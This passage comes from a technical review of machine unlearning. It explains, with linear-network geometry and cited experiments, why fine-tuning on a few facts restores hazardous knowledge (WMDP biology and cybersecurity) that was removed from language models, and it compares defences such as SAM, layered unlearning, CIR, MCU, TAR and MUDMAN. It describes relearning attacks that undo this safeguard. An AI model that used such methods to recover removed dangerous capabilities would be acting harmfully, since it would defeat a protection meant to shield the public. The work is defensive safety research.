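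### The geometry with two weights

The smallest network that shows the effect has two input units, one output unit and two weights. Its output is $w \cdot x$, the sum of each weight times its input. Suppose that it has learned two items with inputs

$$x_1 = (1, 0), \qquad x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

The pairs of weights that give the right output for item 1 form a straight line in the plane of possible weights, and those for item 2 form another. Only the point where the lines cross is right for both items. If we measure weights from that point, the solution is $(0, 0)$, the network's weights $w$ equal its displacement from the solution, and its squared error on an item with input $x$ is $(w \cdot x)^2$.

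Now let forgetting move the weights to $(1, 1)$. The squared error is 1 on item 1 and $1.4^2 = 1.96$ on item 2. If we train on item 2 alone, gradient descent moves the weights straight toward item 2's line and stops when it gets there:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot x_2)\,x_2 = (1, 1) - 1.4\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, -0.12)$$

The error on item 1 is now $0.16^2$, or about 0.026. Training only on item 2 has reduced it by 97 percent.

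Other displacements give the opposite result. If forgetting moves the weights to $(0, 1)$, the network still gets item 1 exactly right. Relearning item 2 moves the weights to $(-0.48, 0.36)$, and the error on item 1 rises from 0 to 0.23.

The effect is useful because helpful displacements are more common than harmful ones. With these two inputs, about 61 percent of all directions lead to an improvement on item 1, whatever the length of the displacement, because doubling it doubles every distance in the picture. For displacements of length 1, the average error falls from 0.5 to 0.32. Hinton and Plaut's argument showed that the damaged weights don't need to be near the solution, although they had at first thought this was necessary. The argument depends on forgetting being equally likely to move the weights in any direction.

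The same picture shows why recovery can peak early. If the weights start at $(0.3, 1)$, the error on item 1 starts at 0.09 and falls almost to zero halfway through relearning item 2. But the weights keep moving until they reach item 2's line, and by then the error on item 1 is back up to 0.083. A similar effect may partly explain why Hu and colleagues' relearning attacks on invented authors became less successful after about 40 steps.

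### How much should come back

*Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) extended this picture to any number of weights. Consider a network with $n$ weights leading to one output unit. It learns two sets of associations, $n_1$ in the first and $n_2$ in the second, where $n_1 + n_2 \le n$. Forgetting adds a displacement $v$ in a random direction to the weights, and the network then relearns only the second set. Stone and Jupp call any improvement on the first set free-lunch learning.

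They prove that improvement is more likely than not. With two weights, the probability of improvement averages 0.68 over random pairs of inputs. It rises as the network grows if the two sets of associations grow in proportion. By their formula, the probability is above 0.90 with 100 weights and 50 associations in each set.

They also calculate the expected improvement. Let $\delta$ be the drop in squared error on the first set. Then

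$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\delta}{n_1}\right] = \frac{n_2}{n^2}\;\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert v \rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of an input vector and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of the displacement. Stone and Jupp fix the displacement's length at 1 and give each component of the input a variance of 1, so $\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2 = n$ and the right side becomes $n_2/n$. With these choices, every forgotten association starts with an average squared error of 1, so $n_2/n$ is also the share of the error that relearning removes.

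The formula follows the same reasoning as the two-weight example, where relearning item 2 removed the part of the displacement along $x_2$ and left the rest unchanged. Relearning $n_2$ items likewise removes the part of the displacement that lies along their inputs. Those inputs cover $n_2$ of the $n$ available directions, and a random displacement has, on average, $n_2/n$ of its squared length in those directions.

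If a network has 100 weights and relearns 90 of its 100 associations, it should recover 0.90 of the error on the other 10. A network with 1,000 weights should recover only 0.09, because most of the displacement then lies in directions that relearning those 90 does not change. Stone and Jupp suggest that greater recovery with fewer weights could be one benefit of pruning, in which a developing brain removes inactive connections.

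Recovery can be very likely but very small. Jupp and Stone (2008), in *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks*, show that when the displacement is random, relearning $n_2$ items makes the other items worse with a probability of at most $4/n_2$. After relearning 400 items, the chance of harm is therefore at most 1 percent, even in a network with a billion weights. The expected gain in that network would be 0.00004 percent of the error.

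These results are all for a linear network, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Stone and Jupp say the results may not apply to some nonlinear networks.

### Training on an unrelated task

The two-weight argument depends only on the direction in which training moves the weights, so even training on a completely new task might help. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, tested this with a network the same size as Hinton and Plaut's. They trained it on 100 associations, damaged it, and then trained it on 5 new associations. They checked whether performance on the original 100 improved, and repeated the test 380 times with different combinations of new associations.

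In one version of the experiment, the damage came from learning another 5 associations. After one pass through the new task, performance on the original set had improved in 241 of the 380 runs (63 percent), but after the fifth pass, fewer than half the runs were still better than before. In the other version, the damage was a random displacement of about the same length. Performance on the original set improved in 248 runs after one pass, and more than half the runs stayed better through all 50 passes.

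Harvey and Stone explain the initial gain by noting that two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The original weights, the damaged weights and the solution to the new task therefore form roughly a right triangle, with the right angle at the original weights. Training moves the network along the longest side, from the damaged weights toward the new solution, which at first brings it closer to the original weights.

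This kind of gain should be small and brief. If the new solution is ten times as far from the original weights as the damaged weights are, the path gets at most 0.5 percent closer to the original weights, 1 percent of the way along. After 2 percent, it is farther away than at the start. The straight-line picture therefore fits the fading gain better than the lasting one. Harvey and Stone list several ways their assumptions fail. For example, real training doesn't move in a straight line, and many sets of weights may solve the new task, so the network can settle on a nearby one. They also note that only the random damage meets their assumption that the displacement has no preferred direction.

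The evidence is also limited because Harvey and Stone counted how many runs improved but not by how much. The 380 runs all started from one set of 100 associations and reused the same 20 small sets, so they are not independent tests. Hinton suggested to them that the gain might not involve old knowledge at all. Training on the new task could make the network's outputs less extreme, which alone can lower the squared error of a network that makes large errors.

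Stone and Jupp later proved that learning a new set of items produces a smaller expected gain than relearning an old one. Learning new items cancels just as much of the random displacement, but fitting their targets also moves the weights in ways that disturb the old associations.

### Recovery and generalization

Performance on the left-out items can also improve because they follow the same rule as the relearned items. A network can learn the rule from the relearned items and apply it to the left-out ones, even if it has never seen them. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, call this "generalization". They use "recovery" only for improvement that depends on the network having learned the items before.

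A baseline network that was never trained on the items helps separate generalization from recovery. Any improvement in the baseline is generalization, and any further improvement in the network that once knew the items is recovery, as with the forgotten airplanes in the work of Siddiqui and colleagues.

Atkins and Murre found recovery without generalization in networks with hidden units, but not in networks without them. They also found that when a change in training conditions produced more recovery, the weights had moved further back toward their original values. This supports Hinton and Plaut's explanation more directly than the error scores do. Stone and Jupp's theorems show that hidden units aren't essential, since recovery occurs in their single-layer networks even when the two sets are statistically unrelated. In their extreme example, a person has forgotten both French and how to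 ride a unicycle. If the same connections stored both skills, practising on the unicycle could improve the person's French.

Experiments on people give mixed results. Stone and Jupp describe a study from 2001 in which volunteers learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard, forgot some of them, and then relearned a few. They also improved on letters they had not relearned. Atkins (2001), in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?*, tested four models of memory that store each item separately and add it to the rest, without adjusting the whole set to reduce its total error. Such models predict that relearning some items should impair the others, and a new study broadly supported that prediction. Whatever the answer is for people, language models should show recovery, because fine-tuning adjusts their weights to reduce errors.

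### When the direction of the damage matters

The results so far depend on how forgetting moved the weights. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) replaces the random displacement with shrinking every weight toward zero by the same factor. Relearning some items then worsens performance on the others on average, and almost always does so in a large network.

A version of the two-weight example shows why. The inputs are the same, and the target for item 2 is 1. The target for item 1 is equally likely to be 1 or $-1$, so the correct weights are $(1, 0.5)$ or $(-1, 2)$. (These are the actual weights, not their differences from the solution.) If forgetting halves the weights, the squared error on item 1 is 0.25 in both cases. Relearning item 2 then adds $(0.3, 0.4)$ to the weights in both cases, which raises the output for item 1 by 0.3. The error on item 1 falls to 0.04 if its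 target was 1 and rises to 0.64 if its target was $-1$, so the average error rises from 0.25 to 0.34.

At the other extreme, some displacements allow full recovery. Jupp and Stone give an exact formula for the improvement after any displacement:

$$\delta = v^\top P\, X_1^\top X_1 (2I - P)\, v$$

The rows of $X_1$ are the inputs of the items that the network does not relearn, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the relearned inputs. If the displacement lies entirely along those inputs, then $Pv = v$ and $\delta$ equals the entire error on the other items, so relearning removes all of it. If the displacement is perpendicular to those inputs, then $Pv = 0$ and the error on the other items does not change. In the original two-weight example, item 1 recovers fully when the displacement is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and does not recover at all when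 it is $(-0.8, 0.6)$.

In networks with several layers, recovery also depends on where the damage is. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes a network that learned to map the spelling of words to their meaning. After the network was damaged and retrained on some of the words, its improvement on the other words varied considerably with the location of the damage.

### Inputs with something in common

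Stone and Jupp's formula predicts little recovery in a large network, yet relearning 10 associations restored 90 others in Hinton and Plaut's network. Part of the reason is that their random strings of 0s and 1s overlapped. Any two such strings share a 1 in about a quarter of their positions, so the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.5. If the strings contained 1s and $-1$s instead, the matches and mismatches would tend to cancel, and long strings would be almost perpendicular.

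Hinton and Plaut calculated that, in a network with no hidden units, a little retraining on one association improves a second association a quarter as much as retraining on the second directly. The quarter is the product of two factors of 0.5. The first arises because random damage tends to push the outputs of overlapping inputs in the same direction. The second arises because the weight change that corrects one association is only partly in the direction that the other needs. Neither factor depends on the size of the network.

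These quarter-sized contributions add up. When the network retrains on 50 associations, one outside the set receives 50 of them. One inside the set receives 49, plus the full effect of its own retraining. At the start of retraining, the ratio of the two improvements is therefore

$$\frac{50 \times 0.25}{1 + 49 \times 0.25} = \frac{12.5}{13.25} \approx 0.94$$

With 10 retrained associations, the same calculation gives 0.77. Hinton and Plaut report that the formula agrees well with simulations of networks without hidden units.

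When the inputs average zero, each retrained association contributes about $1/n$ instead of a quarter. The $n_2$ contributions add up to $n_2/n$, the same figure as in Stone and Jupp's theorem.

A recent reimplementation, cybertronai's *Fast weights with rehearsal*, shows how much this matters. Its network learned 20 pairs of random strings of fifty 1s and $-1$s, then another 20 pairs, and then rehearsed 5 of the first group. Over 30 runs, the rehearsed pairs gained 22 percentage points in accuracy, while the other 15 gained only 0.9. The small gain is more likely due to using $-1$s where Hinton and Plaut used 0s, perhaps together with removing the hidden layer, than to the reason cybertronai gives, which is that random patterns have no shared structure to exploit. Hinton and Plaut's patterns were random too.

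### What this implies for language models

None of these papers covers language models, so the rest of the argument is inferred from their formulas. The deep-network equivalent of the input vector is the direction in which a small change to the weights most affects a particular answer. Two questions overlap if training on one moves the weights in a direction that also changes the answer to the other.

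Suppose first that unlearning were like random damage and that the questions had no common component. Deeb and Roger retrained Llama 3 8B on 628 questions and tested it on others. With 8 billion weights, $n_2/n$ is about 0.00000008. This figure is rough, because Stone and Jupp's $n$ counts only the weights leading to one output unit, and each output unit has its own target. A transformer's inner units have no targets and learn only through their effect on the final answer, so counting all the weights seems fairer. One question might also constrain the weights in many directions. But even with a thousand directions per question, the model should have recovered less than 0.01 percent of the error. It actually got most of the way back to the original model's accuracy.

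Relearning a few items probably restores the rest because the forgotten items have something in common, which could be a component of their inputs, a direction in which unlearning moved the weights, or both. A small change can also raise accuracy sharply if the model scores its right answers only slightly below wrong ones, but it would take an extraordinary coincidence for this to explain recovery across several methods and models.

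These possibilities predict different amounts of recovery. The table shows the share of the squared error that relearning should remove from the items left out, using a very large linear network as an example. Each input has length 1 and two perpendicular parts, one of length 0.6 in a direction common to all the items and one of length 0.8 in a direction of its own. For comparison, one row shows the result when the inputs have nothing in common.

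| Displacement and inputs | 1 item relearned | 10 items relearned | 100 items relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random displacement, nothing in common | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Random displacement, common component | 13% | 31% | 35% |
| Displacement along the common direction | 59% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

In the middle row, relearning can remove at most 36 percent of the error, because the common component accounts for only $0.6^2$ of it. The rest of the random damage lies along directions specific to single items, so relearning other items can't repair it. When the whole displacement lies along the common direction, relearning ten items undoes nearly all of it, however many weights the network has.

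Near-complete recovery in language models looks more like the bottom row. The percentages are for squared error, so they don't carry over directly to accuracy, and a common component that made up most of each input would also allow large recovery after random damage. But the way unlearning works is a separate reason to expect a shared displacement. It applies the same loss to every text in the forget set, and RMU even pushes the activations for all hazardous texts toward the same vector. The simplest way to do that is a change that affects all the texts together, and relearning a few of them would be enough to reverse it.

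Some recent work fits this explanation. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining small networks moves their weights almost exactly along the line of the earlier erasure. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes how repeated unlearning can build up displacement in directions that the forgotten tasks share. In language models, *BLUR* (2025) found that harmless text reverses unlearning more effectively the more it overlaps with the forgotten data.

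The linear theory predicts that relearning recovers the same share of the error however far unlearning moved the weights, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that classifiers resisted relearning better when their weights had moved further. A long displacement may take a deep network into a region where training on an item no longer moves the weights in the same direction as before, so the path back is no longer straight.

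One experiment could help show whether relearning a few items restores the rest because of a shared displacement in the weights or a common component in the inputs. A tester would add random noise to the original model's weights until it did as badly on the forgotten questions as the unlearned model. The tester would then retrain both models in the same way on a few of the questions and test them on the rest. If the noisy model recovered just as well, a common component in the inputs would be enough to explain relearning. If it recovered much less, the direction of the unlearning displacement would have to be responsible. The tester would also need to track the model's other abilities, because noise would damage those too.

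## Why removal by fine-tuning is easy to undo, and what happens when each cause is treated

Relearning a few facts can restore many others if unlearning moved the weights in a direction that all the forgotten facts share. Researchers have proposed more specific reasons why unlearning is easy to undo, and built a defence on each. If a defence makes relearning harder, that is some evidence for the cause it targets. But the defence may work for a different reason, or it may only seem to work because it has damaged the model.

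### Small changes to the weights

Siddiqui and colleagues, whose image classifiers regained forgotten pictures after training on the retain set alone, looked for a property of the weights that would predict which classifiers recover. The simplest candidate was the length of the displacement:

$$d = \lVert \theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}} \rVert$$

Methods that were easy to reverse, such as training on random labels for the pictures to be forgotten, moved the weights only a short distance. Methods that shrink the weights while training on the retain set moved them further, and the resulting classifiers resisted relearning better. Training on the retain set without shrinking the weights did not make the classifier forget.

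They also tested linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models that lie on a straight line between two sets of weights:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + t\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The two models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high at every $t$, and separated by a barrier if it collapses somewhere in between. A barrier separated the original classifier from one retrained without the pictures in the forget set, although both had started from the same random weights. No barrier separated the original from a classifier unlearned with SCRUB, a method that pushes the model's outputs on those pictures away from the original ones. Further training could therefore move the SCRUB classifier back toward the original without its accuracy collapsing along the way.

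Siddiqui and colleagues turned these findings into three defences. The first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Their classifier, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, so the noise alone moves the weights by about $0.02 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 66$. The second directly rewards distance from the original weights. The third tries to build a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint of the line.

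The first two resisted relearning much better than existing methods. The third did less well. It produced a larger barrier than other methods, but its displacement was fairly short, so the length of the displacement predicted resistance better than the size of the barrier did.

However, the classifiers that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. The repair after the noise used 49,500 of the 50,000 training pictures, and using a similar share of a language model's training data would be hugely expensive. Developers often start training a language model from random weights with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so noise of that size could swamp much of what the model has learned. Repairing the model might take close to a second pretraining run.

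*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* takes the same idea further by repeatedly blending the current weights with random ones. If each step keeps 99 percent of the current value, 37 percent of the original value remains after 100 steps, but only 0.004 percent remains after 1,000. By then the model is practically untrained, so the number of steps determines where the method falls between light unlearning and retraining from scratch.

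Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, can by itself bring unlearned knowledge back. This is further evidence that unlearning barely changes a language model's weights. Suppose that unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and quantization then rounds it to the nearest tenth. Both values become 0.3, so the change disappears. Siddiqui and colleagues found no such recovery in their image classifiers, and suggest that a language model has so many weights that each one needs to change only slightly. Since the classifiers still relearned easily, changes small enough to be rounded away can't be the only reason for relearning.

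### Sharp and flat solutions

Two unlearned models can do equally badly on a question even if one needs a much smaller change to its weights to answer it. Suppose the loss on the right answer is 6 in both. For each unit that the weights move in the best direction, the loss falls by 50 in the first model and by 5 in the second. After a move of 0.1, the first model's loss is 1 and the second's is 5.5. The first model is at a sharp point and the second at a flat one, but an ordinary test of forgetting wouldn't show this difference.

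In 2025 Chongyu Fan and colleagues proposed using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing training technique, to steer unlearning toward flat points. In its basic form the objective is

$$\min_\theta \left[\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta + \delta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \right]$$

$L_{\text{unlearn}}$ is low when the model has forgotten, so $\delta$ is the small change in the weights that would bring back the most knowledge, and $\rho$ limits its size. Finding the exact worst change would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one step of length $\rho$ along the gradient, in effect the first step of an attack. It then calculates the unlearning update at that point and applies it to the weights from before the step.

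*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* added SAM to several methods on Llama-3.1-8B and attacked the resulting models with Deeb and Roger's test, retraining them on four-fifths of the facts and testing them on the rest. SAM gave three of the methods practically no protection on a filtered set of WMDP cybersecurity questions. Accuracy here is the average probability that the model gives to the right option, and the original model scored 57.6 percent. After the attack, the gradient-ascent model scored 57.0 percent without SAM and 57.7 percent with it, the NPO model 57.1 percent without and 57.7 percent with, and the RMU model 54.6 percent without and 53.5 percent with.

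SAM helped more with MLP Breaking, which trains the outputs of the MLP layers on hazardous text to be perpendicular to the original outputs. There it lowered the score after the attack from 55.8 to 47.4 percent. The results elsewhere may be weak because SAM protects only against small changes to the unlearned weights. The attack made 100 passes through the retraining questions, which could easily change the weights by more than that.

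### One inhibitor for all the facts

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that unlearning installs an inhibitor, a mechanism that responds to the forgotten subject and suppresses answers about it. If one inhibitor covers the whole forget set, relearning any part of the set disables the inhibitor, and the rest of the knowledge comes back.

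Their defence is meant to create several inhibitors. It divides the forget set into parts, here A, B and C, and unlearns them in stages. The first stage unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. The second unlearns A and B while keeping C, and the last unlearns all three. The first stage can't succeed by suppressing the whole subject, so it has to produce an inhibitor specific to A. An attacker who later relearns B should disable the inhibitors that cover B but leave the one specific to A working.

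The first test used a classifier with 145 weights that recognized clusters of points in a plane. After ordinary unlearning, its accuracy on A was 2 percent, and relearning B raised it to 93 percent. After layered unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A only from 1 to 30 percent. Layered unlearning did not protect B in the same way, and relearning A restored accuracy on B to 96 percent. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because an inhibitor that covers both A and B stops working when the model relearns either one.

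They then unlearned WMDP material from Zephyr-7B and relearned it from either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text. The table gives the accuracy on a part the attacker did not use. The last row uses all six combinations of one relearned part and one tested part.

| Relearned part, tested part | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, ordinary text | Layered RMU, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
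| C, A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B, A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A, C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Average of six | 42.5% | 38.5% | 47.3% | 46.5% |

Layering protected A from an attacker who relearned C, but it left C slightly more exposed to an attacker who relearned A. When the attacker used ordinary text, the averages were nearly equal, so layering had mostly moved the weakness from one part of the forget set to another. It worked better with SimNPO, where it lowered the average by about 9 points for both kinds of relearning text.

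The one-way barrier is good evidence for the hypothesis, since general damage to the model should have made all three parts harder to recover. It's less useful as a defence, because Qian and colleagues split the questions at random, so the three parts cover the same subjects and an attacker's documents would probably include some of A. Using more parts also gets difficult quickly, because the model has to tell each part from every other, and the number of pairs to separate rises from 3 with three parts to 45 with ten.

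### Dominant and minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looks for a common change in the model's activations instead. It applies principal component analysis to the activations that the forget set produces, to find the directions along which they vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that change, but it reversed much less of the change in the minor components. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, and for unlearning with low-rank adapters.

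A simplified, linear analysis of training gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along component $k$:

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps, and $c$ is a constant. If a component with a variance of 100 recovers by 90 percent, a component with a variance of 1 recovers by only 2.3 percent in the same number of steps. It would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90 percent.

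By this formula, every component recovers eventually, so moving the change into minor components would only delay recovery. The same paper gives a second reason the protection might last. Dominant components reflect features that many texts share, so all the attacker's texts push the model back in the same direction. Minor components reflect what is peculiar to one text, so training on the attacker's other texts does little to reverse changes in them, just as relearning item 2 in the two-weight network did nothing to reverse a displacement perpendicular to that item's input.

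The proposed defence, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. An earlier technique by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), applies a similar step to the gradients. The table shows accuracy on the held-out questions after the attack for versions of MLP Breaking. "Years" is Deeb and Roger's set of event dates.

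| Version | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| With MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| With CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| With CIR and SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| With CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

These are some of the best results for any defence against relearning. With CIR and MCU together, the biology score stayed close to the 25 percent that guessing would give, and the model kept nearly all its general knowledge, scoring 64.5 percent on MMLU compared with 65.1 before unlearning. CIR accounts for most of the gain. MCU lowered the scores by only 1 to 4 points on its own, and by a further 3 to 9 when added to CIR.

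As a control, the experimenters removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead of the dominant ones. The model recovered to about 37 percent on cybersecurity, no better than with CIR alone. This supports the explanation that the advantage came from avoiding the dominant components in particular.

The comparison between MCU and SAM is less clear than the paper suggests. In the full results, SAM gave a lower score after the attack than MCU in five of the eight WMDP comparisons where each was added to the same method, although the paper calls SAM's benefits limited and inconsistent. Models sometimes lost more general knowledge with SAM. On biology, RMU with CIR scored 57.2 percent on MMLU when SAM was added and 63.5 percent when MCU was added. MCU did better on the dates in three of four comparisons. The fourth is unreliable, because all five figures for MLP Breaking with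 SAM are identical to those for cybersecurity, which looks like a copying error.

The tests are also small. The filtered sets have 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions, so a fifth of each is about 29 and 41 questions. Differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The experimenters also chose how many components to remove partly based on accuracy after relearning, although the cybersecurity result hardly depended on that number.

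They also tried a stronger attack, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. On cybersecurity, the gradient-ascent model then reached 58.6 percent, slightly above the original, but the model with CIR and MCU reached only 28.7 percent. Nobody who has the original model needs to attack the unlearned one, but the result makes it less likely that the defence works only against one kind of training.

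### Sentences with the same form

The forgotten items may simply share a sentence structure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that this matters more than topic, and re-examines BLUR, the benchmark that had found the opposite. BLUR's models trained for one pass through relearning sets of different sizes, so some took more steps than others. When every model got the same number of steps and its best score along the way was counted, on-topic text lost most of its advantage. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the books. But the scores measured how many words an answer shared with the original model's answer, so some of the gain could come from repairing general damage to the model.

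To measure structural similarity, they count the single-character edits $d(s_1, s_2)$ that turn one sentence into another:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

"Cat" becomes "cart" with one insertion, and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75.

In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained to forget ten invented authors from TOFU and then tested on their full names, given details such as a place and date of birth. Two sets of questions were used for relearning. The first contained other questions about the same authors, with an average similarity to the test questions of 0.23. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test, with an average similarity of 0.45. When the model had unlearned through 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set brought back no names even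 with long relearning, while the second brought them back after a few steps. When SCRUB was used for unlearning, the second set restored the names completely.

This is striking because the first set contains the missing names. One of its items asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and answers Kuwait City. But the test asks for the name of an author born in Kuwait City, and a model that learns a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other, a problem called the reversal curse. The second set trains recall from birthplace to name, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of sentence form from the effect of direction. A fairer comparison would keep the direction the same and vary only the wording.

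The remedy is to paraphrase the forget set into many different structures before unlearning, so that the suppression isn't tied to one form of words. The paper reports that this makes benign relearning less effective, speeds up forgetting and preserves more of the model's general usefulness. It should help most with data such as TOFU, in which many questions follow a template. But models also easily relearn the part of the WMDP forget set that consists of scientific papers, whose sentences already vary. Qian and colleagues also found that ordinary text restored an RMU model's answers to multiple-choice questions better than other multiple-choice questions did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if similarity to the test were decisive.

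### What training can reach

Sondej and colleagues propose that the unlearning process itself is one cause. Once unlearning pushes a coefficient to zero, the gradient no longer reaches the value vector that the coefficient multiplies. This blocks relearning from the same text, as in the Eiffel Tower example, but it also stops further unlearning from erasing the vector. The knowledge stays dormant until another text reactivates it.

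Meta-learning tries to solve this by attacking the model during unlearning. The trainer makes a copy, called the adversary, and trains it on the forget set so that dormant knowledge becomes active. The unlearning gradient is then calculated on the adversary but applied to the main model:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta_{\text{adv}})$$

The best-known defence of this kind is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues. It simulates fine-tuning attacks and trains the model so that its predictions on the hazardous material remain uncertain afterwards. TAR had some success with language models, but it added no resistance when Siddiqui and colleagues applied it to their image classifiers. Qian and colleagues, citing tests by Zora Che and others, say that no defence proposed by then, including TAR, had consistently withstood relearning.

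Sondej and colleagues' own method, MUDMAN, trains one adversary for longer instead of many briefly, and keeps the strength of the unlearning gradient constant. Its main addition is disruption masking. For each weight, the method compares the unlearning gradient $g_u$ with the gradient $g_r$ of the loss on the retain set:

$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } g_u \text{ and } g_r \text{ have the same sign} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

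If the unlearning gradients for three weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, and the retain gradients are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, the method changes the first and third weights and leaves the second unchanged. Masking filters out most of the harmful changes beforehand, whereas other methods let unlearning disrupt useful knowledge and then try to repair it.

The MUDMAN paper reports that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40 percent, mostly because of the masking. Removing meta-learning made MUDMAN clearly less effective on WMDP biology but made little difference in some of the other tests. The comparison used a simplified version of TAR without its first step, which adds noise to the model's representations. The models were also small, and a model that had not unlearned anything scored only 43.5 percent on WMDP biology after the same further training. Guessing would score 25 percent, so even a perfect defence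 could have lowered the score by only 18.5 points.

The attack used the forget set, so it measured new learning as well as recovery. The automated search also tuned MUDMAN's settings to resist this attack. Sondej and colleagues say that Deeb and Roger's test on separate facts could help show whether the method removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

### Which explanations overlap

The explanations based on inhibitors, dominant components and sentence form are largely the same. In each, unlearning makes one change that covers many items, so training on a few of them is enough to reverse it. The explanations differ only in whether they describe that change in terms of the model's behaviour, its activations or the wording of the data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* makes part of this connection by naming topics and syntactic patterns as features that dominant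 components encode.

The same paper analyses CIR in terms of curvature, which measures how steeply the relearning loss rises on either side of its minimum. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a fraction of about $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$ of the displacement remains after $T$ relearning steps with learning rate $\eta$. Directions that matter to many texts tend to have high curvature, so relearning reverses changes along them first. A method that reduces sharpness by looking for flat points may therefore make similar changes to one that avoids dominant components, which could be why SAM and MCU gave similar results when combined with CIR on WMDP.

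If the distance the weights moved determines how easily unlearning is undone, a short displacement should be easy to undo in any direction. But if direction matters, a short displacement along minor components could resist relearning better than a long one along dominant components. Some indirect evidence supports direction. On cybersecurity, MLP Breaking alone raised the model's loss on Wikipedia text by 13 percent, and relearning recovered nearly all the unlearned knowledge. With CIR, the loss rose by 0.1 percent, and relearning recovered much less. However, the loss on Wikipedia text measures disruption, not how far the weights moved. A direct test would scale the displacements from several methods to the same length and attack each model in the same way.

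The dormancy explanation can also be tested separately. If blocked gradients slow the attacker down, the attack should go faster after the dormant units are reactivated, perhaps by adding a little noise to the weights or by training on text that makes the units' coefficients positive. If the obstacle is the direction of the displacement, reactivation should make little difference. Both explanations could be true, since MUDMAN's masking and CIR's filtering limit which changes unlearning makes, while meta-learning helps unlearning reach knowledge that it would otherwise miss.

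### Removal or damage

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has damaged it. In 2025 Xiaoyu Xu and colleagues distinguished reversible forgetting, which a little fine-tuning undoes, from irreversible forgetting. They also asked whether the forgetting was catastrophic, meaning the model lost other abilities too. To tell these cases apart, they compared the model's internal activations before unlearning, after unlearning, and after relearning, because accuracy can collapse while representations remain largely intact.

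By these definitions, forgetting was reversible and not catastrophic in Ataee and Triantafillou's RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B. In their gradient-ascent version of Zephyr-7B, it was catastrophic but partly reversible. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU came closest to this on biology, though only against the attacks in that paper.

Testing general knowledge before the attack catches models that have collapsed, but a model can also lose some of its ability to learn without losing much accuracy. Gradient updates may then no longer improve its answers, so relearning fails even if much of the knowledge remains.

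A better control would teach both the unlearned model and the original harmless new facts, with the same number of steps and learning rate as the attack. If the unlearned model learned these facts much more slowly than the original, its resistance would not be specific to the forgotten knowledge. This control matters most for defences that add noise or train against simulated attacks, since both could make a model harder to fine-tune for any purpose.

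### A method that forgets well and relearns easily

Recent methods can do very well on ordinary tests of forgetting and still fail under relearning. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train low-rank adapters to make a model uncertain about the forget set. After every three steps of repair on the retain set, BLADE takes one step of forgetting, with the loss

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; 0.7 \log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

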